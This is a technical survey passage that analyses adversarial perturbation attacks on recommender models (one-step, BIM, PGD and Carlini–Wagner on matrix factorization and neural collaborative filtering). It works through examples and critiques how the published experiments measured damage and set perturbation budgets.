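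| Unchosen item | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.447, 0.224) | (0.947, 0.724) |

The chosen item now scores 1.11 and the unchosen item 2.14. The margin has fallen from 1.0 to about −1.04, and the loss has risen from 0.31 to 1.34.

The linear approximation predicts a larger fall. The user's change should lower the margin by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and each item's change by 0.5 × √5 = 1.118, which would leave −1.49. The gap of 0.45 is the product of the user's change and the items' changes, which a linear approximation leaves out:

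Δ_u · (Δ_i − Δ_j) = (−0.5, 0) · (−0.894, −0.447) = 0.447

This product has the same sign as the original margin, so it works against the attacker whenever the model ranked the pair correctly. It grows with the square of ε. At ε = 0.1 it would be 0.018, compared with a predicted fall of 0.50, so the approximation is good for small budgets.

The budget also allows a more damaging change than this step. Moving the user's embedding to about (2.28, 1.41), and then moving both items by 0.5 along or against that longer vector, gives a margin of −1.54. A longer user vector increases the effect of the item changes on the margin. The gradient at the starting point does not capture this effect because it treats the items as fixed while the user moves. Later attacks recompute the gradient after each of many small steps.

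A true sign step with ε = 0.5 would change both coordinates of each item by 0.5, and the margin would fall to −1.75. Someone who took the name FGSM literally and kept the same ε would therefore run a stronger attack than this one, which omits the sign.

### From one triplet to the whole model

In the full attack, each embedding appears in many triplets but gets only one change. Its gradient is the sum over those triplets, so the factor 1 − σ(m) no longer cancels. This factor weights a pair by 0.5 when the model scores both items equally and by about 0.05 when the margin is 3, so the attack concentrates on pairs whose scores are already close.

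Sharing one change to an item's embedding across users also weakens its effect on each user. Suppose two users with embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1) both visited a café, and the two triplets have equal weight. The café's embedding then moves a distance ε along (−0.707, −0.707), which lowers each user's score for the café by 0.707ε. An attack on one user alone would lower that user's score by ε.

The gradient for an item combines the embeddings of users who chose it with those of users for whom it served as the unchosen item. This is how an attack computed from training data affects held-out interactions. When one user's visit to a place is held out for testing, the place still appears in the training triplets of its other visitors. Moving its embedding away from theirs also moves it away from that user's, provided the users' embeddings point in similar directions.

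### The comparison with random noise

He et al. trained BPR-MF with 64-dimensional embeddings until it converged, then compared the attack with random changes at the same ε. For Gowalla, they held out each user's latest check-in and ranked it against all the places the user had not visited in the training data. For Pinterest, which has 1.5 million interactions between 55,187 users and 9,916 images, they held out a random interaction per user because the data has no timestamps.

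To compute the gradient, they paired each recorded interaction with one randomly sampled unchosen item, which on Gowalla leaves roughly 1.2 million triplets.

At ε = 0.4 on Gowalla, the attack lowered nDCG@100 on the held-out check-ins by 21.2%, while random noise lowered it by 1.6%. At ε = 1, the attack lowered nDCG@100 by 55.4% but the model's accuracy on the sampled training triplets by only 5.1%. On Pinterest at ε = 2, nDCG@100 fell by 57.8% and accuracy on the training triplets fell by 10.1%.

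A later part of the paper reports how much nDCG falls on three datasets. The third, from the review site Yelp, covers 25,815 businesses.

| Dataset | Items | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinterest | 9,916 | 9.5% | 25.1% | 55.7% |
| Yelp | 25,815 | 22.1% | 42.7% | 63.8% |
| Gowalla | 52,400 | 26.3% | 53.0% | 78.0% |

The result for Gowalla at ε = 1 is 53.0% in this table and 55.4% in the first experiment, so differences of two or three points mean little. The larger differences between datasets follow the size of the catalogue, which explains at least part of them. The list has 100 places on every dataset, but Gowalla has five times as many items as Pinterest that can push the hidden item off the list. The embeddings may also differ in length between datasets, and the same ε does less damage to a longer embedding.

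Catalogue size also explains much of the difference between 55.4% and 5.1%, because in a large catalogue a small loss of accuracy on triplets is enough to push a place off the list. The difference therefore does not show that the attack hurts unseen data more than training data. He and colleagues would have had to use the same measure on both to show that.

### Why the damage is weak evidence of overfitting

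The experiment shows that BPR-MF is far more sensitive to adversarial perturbations than to random ones. He and colleagues conclude from this that the model has learned a complicated function that overfits the training data and generalizes poorly, but a model can be sensitive in this way without overfitting.

The gap between chosen and random changes comes largely from the number of dimensions. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) prove that for a linear classifier with d inputs, random noise typically has to be about √d times as large as the worst-case change to alter the answer. A similar result holds for nonlinear classifiers whose decision boundaries curve only slightly. Their theorems concern changes to inputs, but a matrix factorization score is linear in each embedding, so the same geometry applies to changes in an embedding. If the embedding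 has 64 coordinates, random noise typically has to be about 8 times as large as the worst-case change.

The factor can be larger for a whole triplet. Suppose the embeddings have 64 coordinates but keep the lengths and the margin of the two-dimensional example. With ε = 0.5, the attack lowers the margin by 2.49 in the linear approximation, because the changes to the three embeddings add up. Three independent random changes partly cancel and typically shift the margin by about 0.2, up or down equally often. The attack is 12 times as strong as the noise, and the calculation does not depend on how well the model generalizes. The figure of 13 from He and colleagues compares falls in nDCG, not in margins, so the two ratios need not match, but a gap of this order is unsurprising for a model with 64-dimensional embeddings.

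*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) describes a task on which linear classifiers can be accurate but still misclassify inputs after tiny worst-case changes. With 2,500 inputs, the classifier withstands random noise at least 15 times as large as the worst-case change.

A second weakness of the inference is that the same recommender can look fragile or robust depending on how its embeddings are scaled. If we double every user embedding and halve every item embedding, the preference scores, the recommendations and any overfitting stay the same. In the example, the margin still starts at 1.0, but the attack with ε = 0.5 now pushes it to −3.15. If we instead halve the user embeddings and double the item embeddings, it ends at −0.17. More generally, *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) shows that rewriting a neural network's parameters can make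 its loss arbitrarily more or less sensitive to them without changing how the network performs on unseen data.

Training doesn't choose the scale arbitrarily, because the usual L2 penalty favours a balance between user and item embeddings. But a stronger penalty also makes all the embeddings shorter, as He and colleagues observed on Yelp and Gowalla, so a fixed ε is larger in proportion. A model with a stronger penalty could therefore overfit less and still lose more under the attack.

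The rule that less sensitive models generalize better does not hold in general, even after correcting for scale. In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) used measures of sensitivity that are unaffected by rescaling. They trained image classifiers with and without common methods for preventing overfitting, such as weight decay and data augmentation. The models trained with these methods were often more sensitive to changes in their parameters, yet generalized better. Among the models trained without them, lower sensitivity was associated with a smaller gap between training and test performance, so the relationship depends on how the model was trained. The study included no recommenders, but its results are a reason not to assume that the rule holds for BPR-MF.

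He and colleagues have better evidence for overfitting elsewhere in the paper. Training against the perturbations (the APR defence) improved accuracy on clean data by 11.2% on average over BPR-MF, and the gains were smaller for models with small embeddings, which have less capacity to overfit. These results fit their account but do not establish it. *Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Free* (2023) notes that APR had no theoretical guarantee that perturbations would improve generalization. Zhang, Cao and colleagues, in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation* (2024), proved for a simplified one-item recommender that adding the adversarial term gives a lower error after the same number of training rounds, provided that ε is small enough. Their proof does not assume that the original model overfits.

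He and colleagues did not directly test whether more overfitted models degrade more at a given ε. That would require training several models that overfit to different degrees and scaling their embeddings to the same length before comparing them.

### How large an ε of 0.4 is

Unlike pixel values, embeddings have no fixed scale, so ε is hard to interpret without knowing their length. In the two-dimensional example, an ε of 0.5 is 22% of the length of the user's embedding, 45% of the chosen item's and 71% of the unchosen item's, so the change is not small. If all three embeddings were four times as long, the margin would start at 16, and the same attack would reduce it to 6.5 without changing the order of the items.

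He and colleagues do not report the typical embedding length in the attacked models, but a plot elsewhere in the paper allows a rough estimate. On Gowalla, the combined norm of the user and item matrices stays between 500 and 2,500 during training. If this is the sum of the two matrices' L2 norms, a typical embedding has a length of between 1 and 5, and an ε of 0.4 changes it by 7% to 37%. If the plotted values are instead squared norms, typical embeddings are no longer than about 0.15. A random change of 0.4 would then be more than twice their length, which is hard to reconcile with a loss of only 1.6%. The first reading is therefore more likely, but it still leaves a fivefold uncertainty about how severe the attack was.

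The length also varies between users of the same model. Zhang and colleagues proved that the largest useful perturbation in adversarial training increases with the length of the user's embedding. For five users on Gowalla, nDCG@20 improved as the perturbation grew, then declined sharply past a limit that differed between users. Their method replaces the shared ε with a budget for each user. A user with an embedding of average length gets half the maximum budget, and one with an embedding twice as long gets 73% of it.

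Dividing ε by the embedding's length would make results easier to compare, but it wouldn't remove the problem. In the example with doubled user embeddings and halved item embeddings, a budget of 10% of each vector's length has the same effect as before. But a user embedding can also have a long component that adds the same amount to every item's score, which would enlarge the budget without making the ranking more stable. Reporting the change in margins alongside ε would show the attack's effect more directly.

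### Autoencoders and tensor factorization

In *Adversarial Collaborative Auto-encoder for Top-N Recommendation*, Yuan, Yao and Benatallah (2018) applied the same step to another kind of model, a collaborative autoencoder. This network compresses a user's list of interactions with one set of weights (the encoder) and rebuilds it with another (the decoder). Items with high values in the rebuilt list become the recommendations. On the film-rating dataset MovieLens-1M, the hit ratio at 5 fell from 0.571 to 0.514 when they perturbed the encoder, and to 0.32 when they perturbed the decoder. Gaussian noise on either set of weights left it at about 0.57.

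Perturbing the user embeddings had almost no effect in this model. Yuan and colleagues explain that a user embedding has few parameters compared with the weight matrices and plays only an auxiliary role. The decoder weights include a vector for every item, which makes them the closest counterpart to the item embeddings of BPR-MF.

In *Adversarial Tensor Factorization for Context-Aware Recommendation*, Chen and Li (2019) extended the formula to a model that predicts which tags a user will give an item. The model's score is the sum of three inner products (user and item, user and tag, item and tag), each with its own pair of embeddings to perturb. They used the perturbations for training and measured the accuracy of the resulting recommendations, but did not measure how much the attack harms a trained model.

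## Many gradient steps on user and item embeddings

The one-step attack takes all its gradients from the unperturbed model, whereas an iterated attack recomputes them after every small step. Anelli and colleagues brought iterated attacks to recommenders in a 2020 preprint on embeddings, which adapts BIM and PGD to matrix factorization. *MSAP* (Anelli, Bellogín and colleagues, 2021), the published version, keeps the attack and the accuracy results. Merra's 2021 doctoral thesis, *Adversarial Machine Learning in Recommender Systems*, repeats both.

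The attack updates the change Δ to an embedding with this rule:

Δ ← Clip(Δ + α · Γ / ‖Γ‖)

Γ is the gradient of the BPR loss at the current, already perturbed embeddings. Clip limits each coordinate of Δ to the range from −ε to ε. The step size α is ε/4, so at ε = 0.5 every step has an L2 length of 0.125. BIM starts with Δ = 0, while PGD starts with values drawn from a uniform distribution. Each step takes as much computation as a whole one-step attack, and Anelli and colleagues ran up to 300 steps.

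The rule combines two norms. It uses He and colleagues' L2-scaled step and the L∞ clip from the image version of BIM, where Kurakin and colleagues used the clip with sign steps.

### The two-dimensional example with repeated steps

The example from the one-step attack shows what iteration can add when both attacks have the same L2 budget. The user's embedding is (2, 1), the chosen item's is (1, 0.5), the unchosen item's is (0.5, 0.5), and each may move by a length of 0.5. One full step took the margin from 1.0 to −1.04. Suppose the attacker instead takes steps of 0.125 and, whenever a change grows longer than 0.5, shrinks it back to that length:

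| Steps taken | User's embedding | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2.0, 1.0) | 1.00 |
| 1 | (1.9, 1.0) | 0.41 |
| 2 | (1.8, 1.0) | −0.14 |
| 4 | (1.8, 1.3) | −1.29 |
| 8 | (2.0, 1.5) | −1.51 |
| 25 | (2.3, 1.4) | −1.54 |

The attack first shortens the user's embedding and then lengthens it. While the margin is positive, shortening the vector reduces the margin. After two steps the margin is negative, and lengthening the vector makes it more negative, so the gradient changes direction and later steps undo the first ones. The one-step attack uses the user's whole perturbation budget in the first direction.

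Iteration lowers the margin by 2.54, about a quarter more than the 2.04 from one step. Most of that gain comes early. After four steps, when no embedding can have moved further than 0.5, the margin is already lower than after the one-step attack.

Iteration has a further advantage when the attack covers a whole model rather than a single triplet. The gradient weights each pair by 1 − σ(m), so the one-step attack almost ignores pairs with a large margin m. If the first few steps of an iterated attack happen to reduce such a pair's margin from 3 to 1, its weight in the next gradient rises from 0.05 to 0.27.

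### The experiments on films and music

Anelli and colleagues used MovieLens 1M and their own sample from the music service Last.fm. MovieLens 1M has 1,000,209 ratings by 6,040 users of 3,706 films, and the Last.fm sample has 935,875 listening records of 2,847 users and 33,164 artists. They treated every record as a positive interaction, whatever the rating, and held out one record per user, the latest on MovieLens and a random one on Last.fm.

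They trained BPR-MF with 64-dimensional embeddings for 2,000 rounds, without an L2 penalty. To get AMF, they took the same model after 1,000 rounds and gave it 1,000 rounds of adversarial training against the one-step perturbation. All the measurements are on top-10 lists.

On LastFM with ε = 0.5, one step reduced BPR-MF's nDCG@10 from 0.2033 to 0.1216. PGD reduced it to 0.0080 after 25 steps, 0.0060 after 40 and 0.0051 after 50. For the full comparison, Anelli and colleagues give averages over the different numbers of steps:

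| Dataset and model | Clean nDCG@10 | One step | BIM, average | PGD, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LastFM, BPR-MF | 0.2033 | 0.1216 | 0.0111 | 0.0100 |
| LastFM, AMF | 0.2421 | 0.2147 | 0.1010 | 0.1030 |
| MovieLens, BPR-MF | 0.0447 | 0.0368 | 0.0174 | 0.0172 |
| MovieLens, AMF | 0.0462 | 0.0419 | 0.0228 | 0.0231 |

Adversarial training helped against both single-step and iterated attacks, but far less against the iterated ones. On LastFM, AMF's nDCG fell 11% under a single-step attack and about 58% under BIM and PGD. On MovieLens, it fell 9% and about 50%.

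PGD's random start made almost no difference. PGD did slightly more damage than BIM to BPR-MF and slightly less to AMF. Anelli and colleagues included both attacks to test whether PGD's reported advantage over BIM on image classifiers holds for recommenders. They suggest that BPR is less sensitive to the starting point because its gradients depend on differences between pairs. The result fits Mądry and colleagues' finding on images that different random starts lead to nearly the same loss. Nothing in the study suggests that Anelli and colleagues ran PGD from several starts and kept the most damaging result, which is where a random start helps most.

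### How close the attacked model is to random

Anelli and colleagues write that after about 25 steps, BPR-MF performs similarly to a random recommender and has lost everything it learned about individual users. In the conclusion of the 2021 paper, they write that it becomes worse than random. The reported accuracy figures support neither claim.

A random recommender is equally likely to place the held-out artist at any of roughly 32,800 ranks, once the user's known artists are removed. The nDCG values for ranks 1 to 10 add up to 4.54, so its expected nDCG@10 is 4.54/32,800, or about 0.00014. A score of 0.0080 is nearly 60 times that, and 0.0051 is more than 35 times, although all three would look like zero on a graph with an axis from 0 to 0.25. The attack ruins the recommender for practical purposes, but some of what the model learned survives in the ranking.

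"Worse than random" is true of coverage, the number of different items that appear in at least one user's list. Random lists for 2,847 users would include about 19,100 of the 33,164 artists, while the clean BPR-MF recommended 6,220. During the first 25 steps of BIM, coverage rose to 10,928 as the attack scattered the recommendations. It later fell as low as 1,948. Anelli and colleagues attribute the fall to the model recommending the same few unsuitable items to everybody after 70 or more steps.

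The published version exaggerates this loss of variety. The preprint gives an average Shannon entropy, which measures how evenly recommendations are spread over items, of 11.35 for the clean model on LastFM, 10.17 under BIM and 10.21 under PGD. Anelli and colleagues print 1.17 and 1.21 for the two attacks in 2021, and so does Merra. Those values are impossible, because the entropy would be log₂ 10, or about 3.3, even if every user received the same ten artists. The zero was evidently dropped from both numbers.

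The 2021 paper also reports accuracy by item popularity after 150 steps. On MovieLens, PGD reduced BPR-MF's nDCG from 0.300 to 0.178 for the most popular quarter of films and to 0.000 for the other three quarters. On LastFM, nDCG fell from 0.092 to 0.002 even for the most popular artists. Before the attack, the LastFM model was more accurate for men than for women, with an nDCG of 0.218 against 0.143. Under PGD, the two groups' scores fell to 0.004 and 0.006, which nearly closed the gap. A fairness measure based on such gaps therefore improves when an attack makes the recommendations useless to everyone.

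### What "15 times stronger" measures

On BPR-MF, the one-step attack removed 0.0817 of nDCG and 25 steps of PGD removed 0.1953, so PGD did 2.4 times as much damage. Anelli and colleagues describe PGD's impact as 15.1 times stronger than the one-step attack's after 25 steps, 20.4 times after 40 and 23.8 times after 50. Their ratios are larger because they divide the nDCG that remains after one step by the nDCG that remains after PGD, which for 25 steps is 0.1216/0.0080.

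The published ratio divides the nDCG left after one step by the nDCG left after PGD, so it grows without limit as the latter approaches zero. Between 25 and 50 steps, the ratio rose from 15 to 24, while the share of the original nDCG that PGD removed rose only from 96.1% to 97.5%. A ratio of the losses could not have exceeded 2.5 on this dataset, because one step had already removed 40% of the original nDCG.

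The choice of ratio can even reverse a comparison. Dividing the remainders makes iteration look much more valuable on LastFM, and dividing the losses makes it look more valuable on MovieLens:

| Comparison with one step | Ratio of what remains | Ratio of what is lost |
|---|---|---|
| LastFM, BPR-MF, PGD average | 12.2 | 2.4 |
| MovieLens, BPR-MF, PGD average | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| LastFM, BPR-MF, PGD after 50 steps | 23.8 | 2.4 |
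| LastFM, AMF, PGD after 50 steps | 1.9 | 4.8 |

In the last two rows, adversarial training cuts the advantage of PGD over one step from 24 times to 2 times by the published ratio, but doubles it by the ratio of losses. It doubles because the training removed most of the damage from one step and much less of the damage from PGD, which fits a defence trained on one-step perturbations. The percentages are clearer than either ratio. With 50 steps, PGD reduces nDCG by 97% for BPR-MF and 54% for AMF.

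### The two attacks did not have the same budget

In the published equations, ε limits the L2 length of the one-step change but limits each coordinate of the iterated change, although the comparison is supposed to hold the size of the perturbation fixed at ε = 0.5.

A single-step attack moves an embedding by a length of ε. Each step of an iterated attack has length ε/4, but the rule doesn't limit the total length. Twenty-five steps in the same direction add up to 6.25ε, or 3.125 when ε is 0.5. Spread evenly over the 64 coordinates, this change would move each by 0.39, and the clip would never act. Real gradients are less even. If the gradient's coordinates follow a bell curve and its direction stays constant, the clip limits about a fifth of them after 25 steps, and the change still reaches about 5.1ε. The actual changes are probably somewhat shorter, because the gradient turns as the embeddings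 move. PGD's random start can also add length. If it uses the full range from −ε to ε, the change is about 4.6ε long before the first gradient step.

The formula does not specify whether ‖Γ‖ is the norm of one embedding's gradient, as in He and colleagues' attack, or of the whole matrix. The factor of 6.25 is the same either way, because both attacks divide by the same norm.

A second experiment supports the same conclusion. Anelli and colleagues fixed the number of steps at 25, varied ε from 0.001 to 10, and found that the iterated attacks match the one-step attack at an ε of about 0.1. They conclude that iteration needs only a fifth of the budget. But at ε = 0.1, 25 steps can move an embedding by up to 0.625, or about 0.51 on the bell-curve assumption, compared with 0.5 for the one-step attack. The two attacks therefore did the same damage at nearly the same possible L2 length. The match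 occurred at about 0.1 for both BPR-MF and AMF, although AMF is much harder to damage. A difference in how ε is measured in the two attacks would produce this result. The match is approximate because the neighbouring values tested were 0.075 and 0.25.

A longer perturbation can by itself produce a gain as large as the one on LastFM. When He and colleagues quadrupled the one-step budget from 0.5 to 2, the loss of nDCG@100 grew 3.0 times on Gowalla, 2.9 times on Yelp and 5.9 times on Pinterest. The iterated attack on LastFM, with a perturbation up to 6.25 times as long, increased the loss 2.4 times. Because the datasets and list lengths differ, we can't tell from these figures how much of the LastFM increase is due to perturbation length, but length alone could explain it.

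In the two-dimensional example the two effects can be separated. The table shows the final margin for each attack under each limit, starting from 1.0. The one-step attack under the coordinate limit is a true sign step, and the iterated attack under that limit uses the published rule with 25 steps from zero:

| Limit on each embedding | One step | Iterated |
|---|---|---|
| L2 length of at most 0.5 | −1.04 | −1.54 |
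| Each coordinate at most 0.5 | −1.75 | −2.75 |

Within each row, iteration gives a moderate gain, lowering the margin by a quarter more under the length limit and by about a third more under the coordinate limit. The published comparison is between the top left and bottom right entries, which makes the iterated attack look 84% stronger. Of the difference between those two margins, 0.50 comes from iterating and 1.21 from the larger region. The coordinate limit allows a length of up to 1.41ε in two dimensions and 8ε in 64, so the mismatch could matter considerably more in larger embeddings.

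The mismatch also affects how to interpret the AMF results. AMF is trained with perturbations of length ε, but the iterated attack tests it with changes that may be several times as long. AMF's losses of 50% to 58% show that its protection does not extend to those changes, but leave open whether it would withstand an iterated attack of length ε.

All of this is inferred from the equations. The preprint, the 2021 paper and the thesis print the same clip and the same step of ε/4, so the mismatch is not a slip in one version. But the code may differ from the equations, and if the experiments shrank each embedding's change to an L2 length of ε, the objection does not hold. Anelli and colleagues released their code on GitHub as *msap*, and running it to measure the length of the changes would settle the question.

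Repeating the attack with other software also requires checking the step size. The documentation of Elliot, a library for recommender experiments, gives a default step of 2.5ε divided by the number of steps, so the steps always add up to 2.5ε. In the paper, 25 steps add up to 6.25ε and 50 to 12.5ε before clipping. The sample configuration on the same documentation page overrides the default with a step of 0.00001, and uses 20 steps and an ε of 0.1. If the steps are L2-scaled, as in the paper, they move an embedding by at most 0.0002 in total, 1/500 of the one-step change, so a user who copied those settings would conclude that iterated attacks hardly work.

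### Why denser data seems to protect the model

The preprint includes an experiment, absent from the 2021 paper, on how the dataset affects the damage. Density, the share of possible user-item pairs that appear in the log, is about 4.5% for MovieLens and 1.0% for LastFM. Anelli and colleagues made ten smaller versions of each dataset by removing users and items with fewer than k interactions, with k from 10 to 100, and trained new models on each version.

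On the MovieLens versions, PGD did less damage to BPR-MF as density rose. It removed 43.8% of the nDCG at a density of 5.1% and 28.9% at 13.9%. In a line fitted to all the versions, the loss falls by 9.6 percentage points for each 10-point rise in density, compared with only 0.4 points for AMF. Damage increased with the size of the dataset (users times items) and with the number of users per item. Anelli and colleagues suggest that dense data ties users and items more closely together, which makes the model more stable.

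The experiment cannot isolate the effect of density, because removing rare users and items also shrinks the catalogue, and nDCG would fall less in a smaller catalogue even if the embeddings were no more stable. The remaining films are also the popular ones, which kept much more of their accuracy under attack in the breakdown by popularity. Embedding length could also contribute, since these models had no L2 penalty, and if items with more interactions end up with longer embeddings, a fixed ε changes them proportionally less. Removing interactions at random while keeping the same users and items would test density better, if the experimenter also reported the embedding lengths.

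### What a comparison with equal budgets would need

The published curves may already allow a fair comparison between BIM and the one-step attack. Four steps of ε/4 cannot move an embedding further than ε, so BIM after four steps has at most the one-step attack's perturbation budget. Anelli and colleagues plot nDCG against the number of steps but print no value for fewer than 20. If nDCG on LastFM is already well below 0.1216 after four BIM steps, iteration strengthens the attack on BPR-MF at an equal budget, as it does in the example. PGD cannot be used for this check because its random start also uses some of the budget.

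A proper rerun would attack the same trained models with the same triplets and shrink each embedding's change back to length ε after every step. PGD's random start would also have to lie within that length. Elliot's default step size would suit this test because its steps add up to more than ε, so they can change direction somewhat and still reach the limit. A second run could use the coordinate limit and sign steps for both attacks, which would make the one-step attack FGSM in the original sense.

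Testing a single ε would still not be enough, because the one-step attack might do nearly as well as the iterative one at small budgets and much worse at large ones. The experimenter could vary ε for both attacks and plot the loss of nDCG against the actual L2 length of the changes, with random noise of the same length as a control. The horizontal distance between the two attacks' curves would show how much smaller the iterative attack's changes can be for the same loss of nDCG, which the published factor of five was meant to measure. Repeating the training with several random seeds would show how much of that distance is due to chance.

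## The Carlini and Wagner attack on collaborative filtering

Unlike the one-step and iterated attacks, C&W aims for a chosen error, so anyone who applies it to a recommender first has to choose one. For a ranking, a natural choice is that item i, now outside a user's top-K list, gets into it. To do so it must overtake item k, which holds the K-th place. If the attacker can change i's embedding by δ, the C&W objective becomes

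minimize ‖δ‖² + c · max(s_k − s_i + κ, 0)

where s_i is the preference score after the change. The scores take the place of a classifier's logits, and the second term reaches zero once i leads k by the confidence κ.

### The exact answer for one user

In matrix factorization, changing q_i by δ raises the score of item i by p_u · δ and leaves every other item's score alone. Item k therefore stays the one to beat. If g is the gap s_k − s_i before the attack, the change must satisfy p_u · δ ≥ g + κ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the smallest such change points along the user's embedding and has the length

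‖δ‖ = (g + κ) / ‖p_u‖

In the running example, the user's embedding is (2, 1) and the unchosen item (0.5, 0.5) scores 1.5, which is 1 less than the chosen item. With κ = 0, the smallest change is (0.4, 0.2), which has length 1/√5, or about 0.447. It moves the item to (0.9, 0.7), where its score of 2.5 only ties the chosen item's, so an attacker would set κ slightly above zero. Setting κ to 0.1 raises the length to about 0.492. If only this item may move, the one-step attack goes in the same direction but always moves it by the full ε, which is farther than necessary when ε is large and not far enough when ε is small.

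A numerical search finds the same change only if c is at least 2(g + κ)/‖p_u‖², which is 0.4 here.

DeepFool, an earlier attack on image classifiers, uses this kind of formula repeatedly. As Carlini and Wagner describe it, DeepFool treats the network as linear, calculates the shortest change exactly and takes a step in that direction. It then repeats the calculation, because the network is not linear. In matrix factorization, when only one item moves, the first calculation is exact.

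Letting the user's embedding move as well hardly helps. In the example, the shortest combined change to the user and the item has length 0.445. Moving the user also changes the scores of all the other items, so a different item may take K-th place.

### Several users, or a non-linear scorer

An item has one embedding for all users, so the same change applies to every user. Suppose the item's score trails by 1 for two users with embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1). The smallest change that closes both gaps is (1, 1), which has a length of 1.41, while closing the gap for either user alone would take a change of length 1. If the second user's embedding were (−1, 0), no change could close both gaps, because raising one user's score would lower the other's.

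With thousands of users, the attacker also has to decide which ones to give up on, and no general formula exists for this choice. Instead, the attacker can add up one max term per user and minimize the total numerically. For inner-product scores this total is convex, so gradient descent can find its minimum, but the minimum need not be the best attack. Suppose the gaps are 1 for the user (1, 0) and 3 for the user (0, 1). With c = 2 and κ = 0, the minimum is at (1, 1), which wins the first user but leaves the item 2 short for the second. The change (1, 0) also wins the first user and is 29% shorter.

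With a neural scorer, the attacker needs many gradient steps even for one user, because the gradient changes direction as the item moves.

### The attack on a neural recommender

*Enhancing the robustness of neural collaborative filtering systems under malicious attacks* (2019), a journal article by Yali Du and colleagues, applies C&W to a neural collaborative filtering system and proposes a defence. Du's doctoral thesis, *Design and Evaluation of Factorization-Based Algorithms for Recommendation Systems* (2019), includes the same work as a chapter.

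The model takes a user ID, a film ID, details of the user such as age and occupation, and details of the film such as genre. It encodes these as vectors, joins them and passes them through a multi-layer network, which outputs the probability f that the film is relevant to the user. The attacker changes either the user's vectors or both the user's and the film's:

minimize ‖δ_user‖ + ‖δ_film‖, subject to f ≤ 0.5

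The experiments use the L2 norm. The equations add the changes directly to the inputs, which include IDs, but a fractional ID has no meaning, so the changes presumably apply to the encoded vectors. Deldjoo and colleagues classify the study as an attack on user and item embeddings.

To make the problem solvable, Du replaces the condition with a penalty, c · f. As written, this penalty is poor because it keeps rewarding lower probabilities after the answer has changed. Carlini and Wagner had also found penalties based on probabilities unreliable. In their attacks on MNIST with random target classes, one that stopped at a probability of 0.5 succeeded 55% of the time, while one based on logits always succeeded. Du's experiments avoid most of this problem by using the logit, the number that enters the final sigmoid function.

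Du tested the attack on MovieLens 1M and MovieLens 100K, which has 100,000 ratings of 1,682 films by 943 users. Du held out one film per user and attacked only cases in which the model had ranked that film in the top 10. This gave 1,000 randomly chosen cases on MovieLens 1M and 675 on MovieLens 100K. Against the undefended model, the attack succeeded in 73.2% of cases on MovieLens 1M and 77.8% on MovieLens 100K, with average L2 changes of 0.84 and 1.07 respectively.

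### What the success rate measures

An attack here succeeds if it changes a yes-or-no answer, whether or not the film leaves the recommendation list. A film whose probability falls to 0.49 counts as a success but stays in the top 10 if fewer than ten others score higher. A fall from 0.99 to 0.90 may push a film out of the list, but it counts as a failure. The results give success rates and perturbation lengths but no hit ratio or nDCG after the attack, so they cannot be compared with the losses that He and colleagues or Anelli and colleagues measured on BPR-MF.

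A success rate of 73% is also surprisingly low for C&W, because the objective sets no limit on the length of the change and the attack succeeded every time on image classifiers. Du plots success for values of c between 0.000001 and 0.1. The original attack raises c until it succeeds, so some of the failures may have occurred because c was too small.

Comparing models at a fixed c can also mislead, because the c required for an attack to succeed depends on the scale of the scores. If we multiply all the scores in the two-dimensional example by 10, the ranking and the smallest successful change stay the same, but the required c falls from 0.4 to 0.04. At c = 0.1, the attack would fail on the original model and succeed on the rescaled one, although both are equally fragile. Some training methods, such as distillation, can change this scale.

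### Distillation as a defence

In defensive distillation, a first network (the teacher) learns normally, and a second (the student) learns to reproduce the teacher's probabilities. During training, both divide their logits by a constant called the temperature, T, which pulls the probabilities away from 0 and 1. Du uses T = 10 and adds noise layers and "hints". The noise layers add random numbers inside the student while it learns. The hints are outputs of the teacher's intermediate layers, which the student learns to match before it learns the final probabilities.

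| Training | MovieLens 1M: success | Average L2 change | MovieLens 100K: success | Average L2 change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 73.2% | 0.84 | 77.8% | 1.07 |
| Distillation only | 72.1% | 0.98 | 76.5% | 1.12 |
| One hint, no noise | 78.7% | 0.84 | 73.0% | 1.12 |
| One hint, noise 0.2 | 60.0% | 0.78 | 57.5% | 1.00 |
| Two hints, no noise | 78.1% | 0.87 | 72.0% | 1.08 |
| Two hints, noise 0.2 | 61.2% | 0.73 | 65.3% | 1.04 |

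Distillation alone lowered the attack's success rate by about one percentage point, and most of the improvement came from the noise. On MovieLens 1M, hints without noise made the model easier to attack. The noise had little effect on accuracy. At a noise level of 0.2, the hit ratio at 10 on MovieLens 1M was 0.659 for both hint versions, compared with 0.658 for the undefended model. On MovieLens 100K, it fell from 0.716 to 0.713 with one hint and 0.709 with two. The attack still succeeded against the best-defended model in 57.5% of cases.

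The weak result for distillation alone would be expected from the image research. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, took an older attack that distillation had blocked and divided the logits by T before computing gradients. With this and two other small changes, the attack succeeded on 96.4% of MNIST images while changing 4.7% of the pixels. On an undistilled network it succeeded on 86%. In their later paper, Carlini and Wagner compared networks distilled at temperatures from 1 to 100 and found that temperature had no effect on the average change that C&W needed.

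Du argues for distillation by showing mathematically that the gradient of the model's output is inversely proportional to the temperature T. The argument applies while T is 10, but the deployed model uses T = 1. At that temperature, the larger logits that distillation produces cancel most of the calculated benefit.

The table shows that on MovieLens 1M, distillation alone left the success rate almost the same but made the average change 16% longer, which suggests a little real robustness. Carlini and Wagner also needed longer changes against distilled networks, 2.2 instead of 1.76 on MNIST and 0.60 instead of 0.33 on CIFAR-10.

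Against the models trained with noise, by contrast, the average change was smaller than against the undefended model. If the averages cover only successful attacks, this could be a selection effect, because a defence that stops the hardest cases leaves only the easier ones in the average. Taking the median over all attacked cases, and counting each failure as a larger change than any success, would avoid this. Every success rate in the table is above 50%, so this median could be calculated for each model.

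Carlini and Wagner recommend a transfer test as a second check on defences. The attacker creates high-confidence adversarial examples on an undefended model and tries them on the defended one. On MNIST, nearly all examples transferred to a distilled network at a confidence of κ = 40, compared with κ = 20 between two ordinary networks. The test would help show whether noise training removes small harmful changes or only makes them harder to find with gradients. It does not work directly on embeddings, because the coordinates have different meanings in separately trained recommenders. The attacker would have to change inputs that both models share, such as a user's age or a film's genre.

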